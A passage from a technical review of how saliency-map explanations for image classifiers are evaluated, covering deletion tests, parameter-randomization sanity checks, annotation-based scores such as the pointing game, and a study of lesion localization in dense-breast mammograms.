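They removed patches in steps of 5% and measured the area under the confidence curve, so a lower area is better. The brackets contain their 95% confidence intervals. Gradient Attention Rollout is a method for transformers that combines attention with gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 (0.348–0.363) | 0.476 (0.438–0.514) | 0.409 (0.383–0.435) | 0.512 (0.479–0.546) |
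| Grad-CAM | 0.347 (0.338–0.356) | 0.323 (0.304–0.342) | 0.332 (0.314–0.350) | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 (0.340–0.353) | 0.327 (0.311–0.342) | 0.342 (0.327–0.357) | 0.336 (0.318–0.355) |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 (0.351–0.366) | 0.388 (0.366–0.410) | 0.383 (0.362–0.403) | 0.417 (0.390–0.444) |

The scores of the two leading methods don't support Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the replacement strategy. Gradient Attention Rollout is ahead by 0.001 with black, Grad-CAM is ahead by 0.004 with the lowest brightness and by 0.010 with white, and they tie under attention masking. Their intervals overlap with every strategy, so with 116 scans these changes of order could easily be chance.

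Checking whether intervals overlap is a rough test, and the intervals here are probably too wide, because Poolpol and colleagues computed one for each of the three classes and averaged the limits. Averaging three independent estimates should reduce the uncertainty, and if the classes are about equally uncertain, the correct intervals would be narrower by a factor of about 1.7. Even then, the intervals of the two leading methods would overlap in all four columns. A better test would compare the two methods scan by scan, because both ran on the same scans and some scans are harder than others. That might reveal a real difference that can't be seen in the published averages.

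The table much more strongly supports a different conclusion, that the replacement strategy determines whether the test separates a good map from a random one. With black, Grad-CAM scores 0.347 and the random order 0.355, and their intervals overlap. With attention masking, the scores are 0.336 and 0.512, and the intervals are far apart. Most of this change is in the random order's score. Impossibly dark patches seem to ruin the prediction wherever they are, much as the average colour did in Hooker and colleagues' experiment without retraining. With white, Grad-CAM is clearly ahead of random. Black therefore fits better than white with Poolpol and colleagues' claim that methods perform much like random masking under fixed-intensity fills in general.

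The broad order of the methods was fairly stable across the four strategies. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout always had the two lowest scores, and under attention masking and the lowest-brightness fill, their intervals didn't overlap with any other method's. Apart from the random order, HiResCAM always came last. Draelos and Carin's proof in favour of HiResCAM doesn't cover transformers, so this result doesn't contradict it.

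Some of Grad-CAM's lead may come from its maps being class-specific. Maps made from attention alone are class-agnostic, so Poolpol and colleagues also built class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging the maps for all three classes. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, and Gradient Attention Rollout's rose from 0.336 to 0.409. Plain attention from the last layer scored 0.407. They attribute part of the advantage to targeting a specific class. But they also replaced the ReLU with absolute gradients in these versions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of class-specificity.

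Two problems would make the study harder to repeat. The GMAR method's score under attention masking is 0.412 in the table of replacement strategies but 0.445 in the main table, though these should be the same measurement. The paper also warns that results can depend on whether confidence is measured for the predicted class or the true class, but the class used is missing from its description of the method. Accuracy was 57%, so the two classes differ for about 50 of the 116 scans. The published code should resolve this.

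Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that trends in performance stayed consistent whichever fill replaced the deleted pixels. They tested ten explanation methods on two convolutional networks and two transformers, blackening the top-ranked pixels in steps of 10%. They also tried blur, random noise and the other replacements suggested by Sturmfels and colleagues. The main text gives the result in a single sentence without figures, so readers can't tell whether every method kept its place or only the best and worst did.

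The two papers may not disagree by much. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, Elisha and colleagues' deletion scores range from 11.4 for the best method to 20.3 for the worst, on a scale of 0 to 100. A gap that large could well remain if the fill changed. But Score-CAM and Grad-CAM score 14.59 and 14.73, only 0.14 points apart, so any claim that one is better than the other would need checking under each fill.

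## The parameter randomization test

The parameter randomization test replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, computes the explanation map for the same image again, and measures how much the map has changed. If the map stays the same, it can't contain much information about what the classifier learned. Deletion tests, by contrast, damage the image and leave the classifier unchanged.

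*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed the test because a map can look right for reasons unrelated to the classifier. An edge filter will outline a bird in a photograph without a classifier, and some explanation methods produce very similar pictures.

### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started at the output layer and replaced the weights layer by layer, computing the map after each replacement, until no learned weights were left. In the independent version, they replaced one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution led to the same results.

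The largest experiment in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet in 17 blocks, including biases and batch normalization. The paper also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The main explanation methods tested were the input gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

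They compared the maps before and after with four measures:

- the rank correlation of the signed values
- the rank correlation of the absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each map

To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise. All four similarities were close to zero.

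A companion test, data randomization, trains a second network on the same images with their labels shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network classified more than 95% of these images correctly, which it could do only by memorizing them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. If a map explains how a scan relates to a diagnosis, it should look different for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

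### Which maps changed

Adebayo and colleagues report that the input gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed on any network or dataset. For an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually the same with completely random weights as with trained ones.

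The two failures are largely one finding, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Later summaries can make the result sound broader. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) write that "many" of the methods gave nearly identical maps after randomization, but this is clearly true of only these two. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether the sign of the attributions is kept.

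With absolute values, the rank correlation for those two methods stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. With signed values, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply something by the pixel values, which don't change when the weights do.

Suppose four pixels have the values 8, 4, 2 and 0, and the gradients of the trained network are 1, −1, 1 and 1. Gradient times input is then 8, −4, 2 and 0. If randomization changes only the signs of the gradients, the absolute map is always 8, 4, 2 and 0, so its rank correlation with the original is 1. The signed correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its average over the eight possible maps is 0. The same pair of maps can therefore clearly fail or clearly pass the test, depending on whether the signs are kept.

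According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test if the attributions keep their signs. But someone who sees only the absolute values can still mistake a random network's map for a trained network's.

The choice of measure also matters for Grad-CAM. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation both had SSIM scores near the top, although Adebayo and colleagues class Grad-CAM as sensitive to randomization. This may be because SSIM treats two flat patches as identical, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU can leave large areas at zero.

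The test with random labels gave similar results. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit. The Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit was still easy to recognize.

### Why guided backpropagation hardly changes

In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU unit passes a derivative down only if the unit was active, meaning that its output was above zero. Guided backpropagation adds the condition that the derivative arriving from above must also be positive:

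$$R_{\text{below}}=\begin{cases}R_{\text{above}} & \text{if the unit was active and } R_{\text{above}}>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This produces cleaner pictures, but they no longer show the derivative of the class score.

A small network shows what the extra condition does. Its input is an image with three pixels, 5, 1 and 1. One unit subtracts the second pixel from the first, and another subtracts the third from the first, so both output 4. The class score is a weighted sum of these outputs, and the weights in this top layer are randomly 1 or −1.

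| Top-layer weights | Input gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 2, −1, −1 |
| 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 0 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 1, −1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| −1, −1 | −2, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Average | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |

The average gradient is zero, because random weights are as likely to reverse a unit's pattern as to keep it. Guided backpropagation never reverses a pattern, so its average is a copy of the image's contrast, with the first pixel bright and the other two equally dark. In a layer with hundreds of units, the result of a single random draw is usually close to this average, so the weights above hardly affect the map. Random filters in the first layer can produce a similar copy, because each filter is active where the image resembles it, and adding up the active filters roughly reproduces the image.

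Nie, Zhang and Patel analysed this mathematically in 2018. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary, the analysis showed that guided backpropagation and deconvolution partially recover the input, and that under certain conditions random Gaussian weights make no difference.

Methods that pass only positive contributions down, such as the z+ rule of relevance propagation, can lose information about the upper layers in another way. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly beneath it and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts in the first unit, the ratio between the two units is 2:1 after one layer, 5:4 after two and 14:13 after three. If it all starts in the second unit, the ratios are reversed. After three layers, the two starting points therefore give almost the same map.

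*When Explanations Lie*, a 2020 paper by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, is about modified backpropagation rules. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues name Sixt and colleagues among those who suggest discarding methods that do badly in the randomization test. Binder and colleagues oppose this practice.

### The role of the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the test because of the images used. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond mostly to the digit, which is also what a trained network should use. The maps for the two networks would then be similar, and both would be correct. ImageNet photographs often show one centred object and could cause the same problem.

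In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learned and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the effect of training over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the map that network $M$ gives for image $x$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original test includes only ordinary tasks, so others were designed in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one.

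In their first experiment, they erased half of some digits and trained a network to classify images as intact or half-erased. The guided backpropagation map of an intact digit differed clearly from the map produced with a network with random weights. In their second experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

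Another experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. The maps for a network fine-tuned to about 77% accuracy marked only the relevant photograph, while the maps for a random network and for a pretrained network without fine-tuning marked both.

These experiments refute the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They don't contradict the theory about upper layers, because training changed the lower layers as well as the upper ones, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Yona and Greenfeld show example pictures rather than similarity scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

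They still accept that nobody should use a method that is independent of the model. They object that a careful version of the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass it. That seems right, but it doesn't much help someone whose network classifies ordinary photographs. If guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for a trained and an untrained network on those photographs, its sensitivity on another task doesn't make the picture informative.

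### Noisy maps and surviving features

Binder and colleagues found that the randomization test and a deletion test ranked methods very differently. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), and for the deletion test they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the deletion test, but guided backpropagation did worse than those three methods in the randomization test.

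One of their explanations is that the test rewards noise. For two patches $A$ and $B$, the part of SSIM that compares patterns is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero. With variances of 0.09 and a constant of 0.0009, the result is about 0.005, almost a perfect score. A program that ignored both the image and the network and printed fresh random numbers each time would therefore do extremely well. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and squared error, so changing the measure to one of these doesn't solve the problem.

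Input gradients in deep ReLU networks can resemble noise, so a large change in the gradient map might mean that the map depends on the learned weights, or only that any disturbance scrambles it. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues shows that noise produces a low similarity, so a high similarity is meaningful, but a low one could have either cause.

Their other explanation is that cascading randomization leaves much of the network intact until its last stages. If the output of the lower layers doesn't depend on a patch of lake, no choice of weights above them can make the network's output depend on it, so a faithful map should give the lake a value near zero both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept the lower part of a VGG-16 network and randomized the rest with five different seeds. Relevance propagation still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish, but not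 water or grass.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two inputs to a unit differ in strength by a factor of ten, and their weights come from the same bell curve around zero. When the stronger input contributes positively, the chance that the weaker one contributes more is only about 3%. With nine weak inputs for every strong one, the chance that the weak ones together contribute more is at most about 9%. The formula behind these figures is

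$$P=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

where $K$ is the smallest ratio of a strong input to a weak one, and $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of strong and weak inputs.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, cause a similar problem when only one layer is randomized. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits still correlated strongly with the original ones. The map also barely changed, as a faithful map should when the network's outputs remain similar.

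These arguments make a convincing case against using the test to rank methods. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even when no trained layer or strong learned feature was left. Its good deletion scores don't prove that it explains the classifier either, since a map of an object's edges can score well because the object matters to the classifier. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests, guided backpropagation did no better than an edge filter.

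Binder and colleagues agree that changing the parameters should change the explanation, but they would use the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has an effect. Used this way, the 2018 results are still evidence against guided backpropagation on the tasks that Adebayo and colleagues used, but they don't show that the gradient is better than Grad-CAM or that relevance propagation should be discarded.

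### Smooth and Efficient MPRT

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test, which they call the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), with two new versions. Both avoid the top-down order, and each addresses the noise problem differently.

Smooth MPRT applies SmoothGrad's averaging over $N$ noisy copies to the maps from before and after randomization, then compares the averages:

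$$q=\rho\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_i,\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat e_i\Big)$$

Here $e_i$ is the map of copy $i$ for the original network, $\hat e_i$ is the map for the randomized one, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure. Averaging removes some of the noise that would otherwise make the maps look unrelated. Hedström and colleagues randomized the network from the bottom up. They recommend 50 copies because the scores changed little beyond that.

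The similarity scores of the gradient and SmoothGrad rose strongly, making these methods look worse, while those of guided backpropagation and z+ relevance propagation hardly changed. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had therefore made the gradient methods look better, as Binder and colleagues predicted, but most of the gap remained. The remaining gap supports part of the original conclusion, at least under this measure and amount of smoothing.

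Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts the values of each map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative increase after the whole network has been randomized:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Entropy is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values are spread evenly across the bins. If 90% of the pixels fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.325. If randomization makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.693, and the score is 1.13. A random network's output is less certain, so its map is expected to be less orderly.

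Efficient MPRT scores how much a map's entropy rises after randomization. This avoids rewarding a method whose maps were already noise, because their entropy can't rise much further. But the entropy is calculated from a histogram of pixel values, which doesn't record where the pixels are. If randomization moves the highlight from a dog to a tennis ball and leaves the same mix of values, the score is zero, as it would be for an unchanged map. Efficient MPRT therefore can't replace the original test of whether the map depends on the weights.

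Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten methods, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a small network on each of the two MNIST datasets. No method was consistently best, and none produced maps with as much entropy as a random map, even when the network's weights were fully random. They conclude that all the methods underperform in absolute terms. That follows only if a faithful map of a random network should be random. This is doubtful, because a random network still responds to some parts of an image more than others.

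### What a paper has to report with a "pass"

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the tests as "sanity checks" to run before using a method, but the term now covers other procedures. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses it for both parameter randomization and remove-and-retrain, and the title of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) applies it to evaluation scores. In *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023), the check replaces the weights with ones trained for other vision tasks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that "randomizing" can itself mean either drawing new weights or shuffling the trained ones. A paper therefore has to name the test and describe the replacement weights.

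The order of randomization can reverse the result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which explains why a network places two images close together or far apart, reports three rank correlations for the fourth layer: 0.02 when layers are randomized from the top down, −0.18 from the bottom up, and 0.92 when only that layer is randomized. A reader who saw only the 0.92 would conclude that the map barely depends on the weights.

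The result of the test can also depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three fully connected layers of VGG16 and compared SplitLRP maps from before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, one map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomization, although the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the chance level of 0.10. Cosine similarity can be high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the two-patch maps (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they rank the patches in opposite order.

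Authors also need to say whether they kept the signs and how they normalized the maps. Dividing by the largest value makes the scale of the whole map depend on one pixel. If randomization doubles the highest value and leaves the others unchanged, the rest of the map appears to fade by half. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the mean squared value, which depends on every pixel, and zero still means no contribution. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't affect rank correlation, but it can affect SSIM and squared error.

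The choice of class matters here too, because a random network will usually predict a different class. Some maps may also become constant, which leaves their correlation undefined. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found this for two methods on a fully random ResNet-50 and set their similarity to 0. This is reasonable, but a table of these scores doesn't distinguish a constant map from one that changed completely. The paper also gives the number of test images, 565. An evaluation should also report the number of random seeds, because each set of random weights is only one draw.

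The test also needs a threshold for passing. *GAM* (2021) says its method passed, based on example pictures, and *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* passes any method whose similarity falls as more layers are randomized. Under the second rule, a method passes whether its similarity falls from 1 to 0.9 or from 1 to 0.

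## Comparing maps with object and lesion annotations

Researchers can score a map by how well it matches a box or outline that someone has already drawn around the object in a photograph or the lesion in a scan. Unlike deletion tests, which alter the image, and the randomization test, which alters the classifier, this comparison leaves both unchanged.

### Peak, share and overlap

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the simplest of these scores, the pointing game, in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. For a class present in the photograph, the tester computes the map and finds the point with the highest value. If that point lies on an object of the class, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. Accuracy is the share of hits for each class, averaged over the classes. Only the location of the highest point counts, even if the network misclassified the photograph.

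The score depends on how far outside the object a peak can be and still count as a hit. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 15 pixels so as not to penalize class activation maps, which had only 7 cells along the shorter side, compared with 224 pixels in the photographs. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this margin raises the share of the image that counts as a hit from 20% to 34% for an object of 100 by 100 pixels, and from 0.2% to 3.2% for one of 10 by 10.

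Smoothing can also move the peak. Suppose one background pixel has the value 12 and its neighbours have the value 0, while three adjacent pixels on the object have the values 8, 9 and 8. The peak is in the background, so the map scores a miss. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours lowers the background pixel to 4 but keeps the middle of the object above 8, which turns the miss into a hit. Zhang and colleagues blurred the gradient, deconvolution and relevance propagation maps, which slightly improved their accuracy.

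Another score is the share of the map's total, often called its energy, that falls inside the outline. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) call it relevance mass accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*:

$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}R_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

$R_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, and $G$ is the set of pixels inside the outline. The formula requires a map without negative values, and there is no agreed way to get one from three signed colour channels. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways and reported each method's results using the one that worked best for it. They also used rank accuracy, which takes as many top-ranked pixels as the outline contains and calculates the fraction that lie inside it. Trigger recall in Yang and colleagues' BackX benchmark is the same calculation.

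Intersection over union measures the overlap between a map and an annotation. The tester keeps the part of the map with values above a threshold, then divides the area this part shares with the annotation by the area the two cover together, so a perfect match scores 1.

A ten-cell image can show how much these settings matter. Suppose the object covers four cells with map values of 10, 4, 2 and −4, and the other six cells have values of 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 and −6.

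| Score | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Highest value | Hit |
| Share inside | Negative values set to zero | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Share inside | Absolute values | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| Share inside | Positive values squared | 120/130 = 0.92 |
| Share inside | Signs kept | 12/10 = 1.20 |
| Overlap | Threshold at 15% of the maximum | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Overlap | Threshold at 50% of the maximum | 1/4 = 0.25 |

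When the signs are kept, the share exceeds 1 because negative values in the background reduce the total. The overlap meets the common cutoff of 0.5 at only one of the two thresholds.

The ranking of maps also depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues' excitation backpropagation passes only positive contributions down through the network. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which leaves the most distinctive part of the animal. With GoogLeNet on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game and the plain one 79.3%. Zhang and colleagues also drew boxes around the thresholded maps on ImageNet and counted a box as wrong if it overlapped too little with the annotated box. The contrastive version did worse on this test, with 57.0% of boxes wrong against 38.7% for the plain one, because a box around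 an elephant's head matches the whole elephant poorly.

Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each method, and the best values ranged from zero to five times the map's mean. Class activation mapping had an error of 48.1% in this test. This figure isn't comparable with Zhou and colleagues' figures, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct label and so counted only misplaced boxes as errors.

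### Pointing at the middle

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a dot at the centre of every image can score well in the pointing game. Zhang and colleagues found that it scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, slightly more than the 68.1% that relevance propagation scored there on one of the networks. On COCO, where scenes are more crowded, the dot scored 27.7%. An accuracy of 70% would therefore barely beat the dot on PASCAL VOC 2007 but far exceed it on COCO.

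Even a map that scores higher than the dot may not be faithful. The annotation records only where the object is, so a high score shows plausibility. In one of Zhang and colleagues' photographs, the map for "sink" marks the tap, which they present as a failure caused by how often sinks and taps appear together. But if the network had learned to recognize sinks by their taps, the map was faithful, like the one that marked the watermark in the horse picture.

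### Planting the evidence

If researchers know that the network had to use what is inside an outline, a map that matches the outline is evidence of faithfulness. Yang and colleagues used watermarks to ensure this. Arras and colleagues used questions about computer-rendered scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the relevant outline is the sphere's. The outline changes with the question, so a method can't do well by marking every object in the scene.

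Arras and colleagues' benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 scenes, 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that are more complex. The network combines a convolutional part with layers that process the question and compare positions in the image. It answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly, and they scored the maps only for correct answers. The table gives the average share of each map that falls inside the outline.

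| Method | All objects asked about | Objects over 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Input gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

The input gradient scores well below Integrated Gradients overall but slightly above it on large objects. Arras and colleagues attribute the higher scores on large objects to easier questions. Some of the increase must also come from chance, because a larger outline contains more of any map, even an uninformative one.

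These are also the best scores that each method could get, since the tuning used the benchmark's own outlines. Integrated Gradients got 0.71 with a baseline of the average colour and 0.27 with the black baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. The higher score is partly due to the grey backgrounds of the scenes. The average colour is close to that grey, which keeps the attributions there near zero.

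Grad-CAM and deconvolution did by far the worst. Arras and colleagues blame Grad-CAM's result on its averaging of the gradients, a step that Draelos and Carin also criticize. The averaging makes no difference in some networks, but it does in this one because seven fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer.

The comparison still assumes that the network used only the object. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself, and the scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. This suggests that the object is important, but the network also has to find the tiny cyan sphere among the other solids, and a faithful map could give some weight to the solids the network ruled out. For the complex questions, Arras and colleagues drew three alternative outlines because there is no single way to decide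 which objects are relevant.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) offers a way to measure which parts of an image the network used. It contains 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each bird built from a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns it into another species. A tester can render the same bird without its beak, measure how far the class score falls and compare that fall with the total importance the map assigns to the beak. This avoids covering the beak with a grey patch, although a bird without a beak may still be unlike the images the network was trained on. The birds are also much simpler than photographs, so a method that explains them well might not work as well on other images.

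### Lesions in dense breasts

Medical researchers can't plant a tumour so easily, and they usually have only a radiologist's outline. Jaheen (2026), in the preprint *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, shows how carefully such an outline must be used. Dense breast tissue and many lesions both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide the lesions. Jaheen asked whether explanation maps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts.

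The study used 1,345 malignant views (images of one breast from one angle) from 751 patients. Of these views, 632 showed dense breasts and 713 did not. Jaheen trained five versions of each of three convolutional architectures (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) to tell malignant from benign lesions, so that every view could be explained using a classifier that had not been trained on that patient's images. The three explanation methods were Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients from a black baseline, and occlusion with a blurred window 12.5 mm wide. Jaheen scored only the positive part of each map inside the breast.

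A peak counted as a hit if it lay within 5 mm of the lesion. The chance level is the area of the lesion plus this 5 mm margin, divided by the area of the breast. For a round lesion of 2 cm² in a breast of 102 cm², it is about 5%.

The other score, energy lift, compares the map's average value on the lesion with its average value on the rest of the breast:

$$\lambda_E=\log_2\frac{E/|M|}{(1-E)/|B\setminus M|}$$

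Here $E$ is the lesion's share of the map, $|M|$ the lesion's area and $|B\setminus M|$ the area of the rest of the breast. The logarithm gives the score in bits, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. If a lesion of 2 cm² gets 8 units of the map and the other 100 cm² of the breast get 100 units, the averages are 4 and 1 units per cm², so the ratio is 4 and the score is 2 bits. The lesion's raw share is 7.4%, compared with the 2.0% that an even map would give. If the lesion covered 10 cm² of the same breast, a share of 7.4% would be below chance and the score would be −0.44 bit. Jaheen also mixes 1% of an even map into $E$, which keeps the score finite when the lesion gets nothing and hardly affects the example.

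Grad-CAM's peaks hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% of those in other breasts. A random peak would hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so the chance hit rate doesn't explain the difference. The energy lift was also 0.86 bit lower in dense breasts, which corresponds to a 45% lower ratio.

But calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in this dataset's dense breasts, compared with 31.8% in the other breasts. Calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses, so this difference alone would produce a gap of about 0.5 bit (26.9% of 1.81). Small lesions are also harder to localize, and Jaheen cites Saporta and colleagues' *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) on this point. Jaheen therefore adjusted the gaps for differences in case mix, including lesion type and size, breast size and view angle.

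| Method | Lift gap in bits, unadjusted | Same adjustment for all methods | Separate adjustment for each method | Gap in hits per 100, unadjusted | Gap in hits per 100, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −0.19 | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −0.24 | −12.7 | −6.8 |

The adjustment shrank Grad-CAM's gap from −0.86 to −0.15 bit. Only occlusion's gap remained statistically significant, and that result is fragile. The main analysis assumed that case mix affects all three methods equally, so it added about 0.7 bit to every gap, and occlusion had the largest gap before adjustment. A statistical test favoured adjusting each method separately, which left three similar, non-significant gaps. Occlusion's gap also came mostly from EfficientNet, at −1.19 bit, compared with −0.07 for ResNet-50.

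It isn't clear that one should adjust for lesion type. If dense tissue hides masses, so that radiologists find mostly calcifications there, density partly causes the difference in lesion type, and the adjustment removes some of the effect the study set out to measure. Grad-CAM still had a gap of −0.51 bit when Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density can't influence. The pointing game results are also less reassuring than the lift results. About half of Grad-CAM's gap in hits remained after the full adjustment, although the remaining gap was not significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests.

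### What the controls added

Jaheen's image-only control is a map made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one to mark small bright spots. This map scored 0.44 bit lower in dense breasts, so lesions stand out less there. All three methods had larger unadjusted gaps, but only occlusion's was significantly larger than the control's after correction.

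Grad-CAM maps showed no density gap when the networks' weights were randomized. Integrated Gradients gave the same result on ResNet-50, the only network on which Jaheen tried it. The gap therefore depends on something the classifiers learned.

In a further control, Jaheen filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue, recorded how far the malignancy score fell, and subtracted the average fall for regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, even after adjustment. Some of the maps that missed the cancer may therefore have been faithful to classifiers that were using something other than the lesion. In ROAD tests, removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the score more than removing the lowest-ranked ones in 94% to 99% of views, which also suggests that the maps contained real information about the classifiers.

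The study has one author and one dataset, made from digitized film, so it needs repeating on modern digital mammograms. A radiologist had found every lesion in the dataset, so it lacks cancers fully hidden by dense tissue. Several of the most interesting results, including the separate adjustments and the −0.51 bit, come from exploratory analyses that Jaheen added after the main one. Most of the results use a single training run per classifier. When Jaheen trained the networks twice more for Grad-CAM, the adjusted gap had a standard deviation of 0.19 bit between runs, which is larger in size than the remaining gap of −0.15 bit.

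### Brain scans with a known answer

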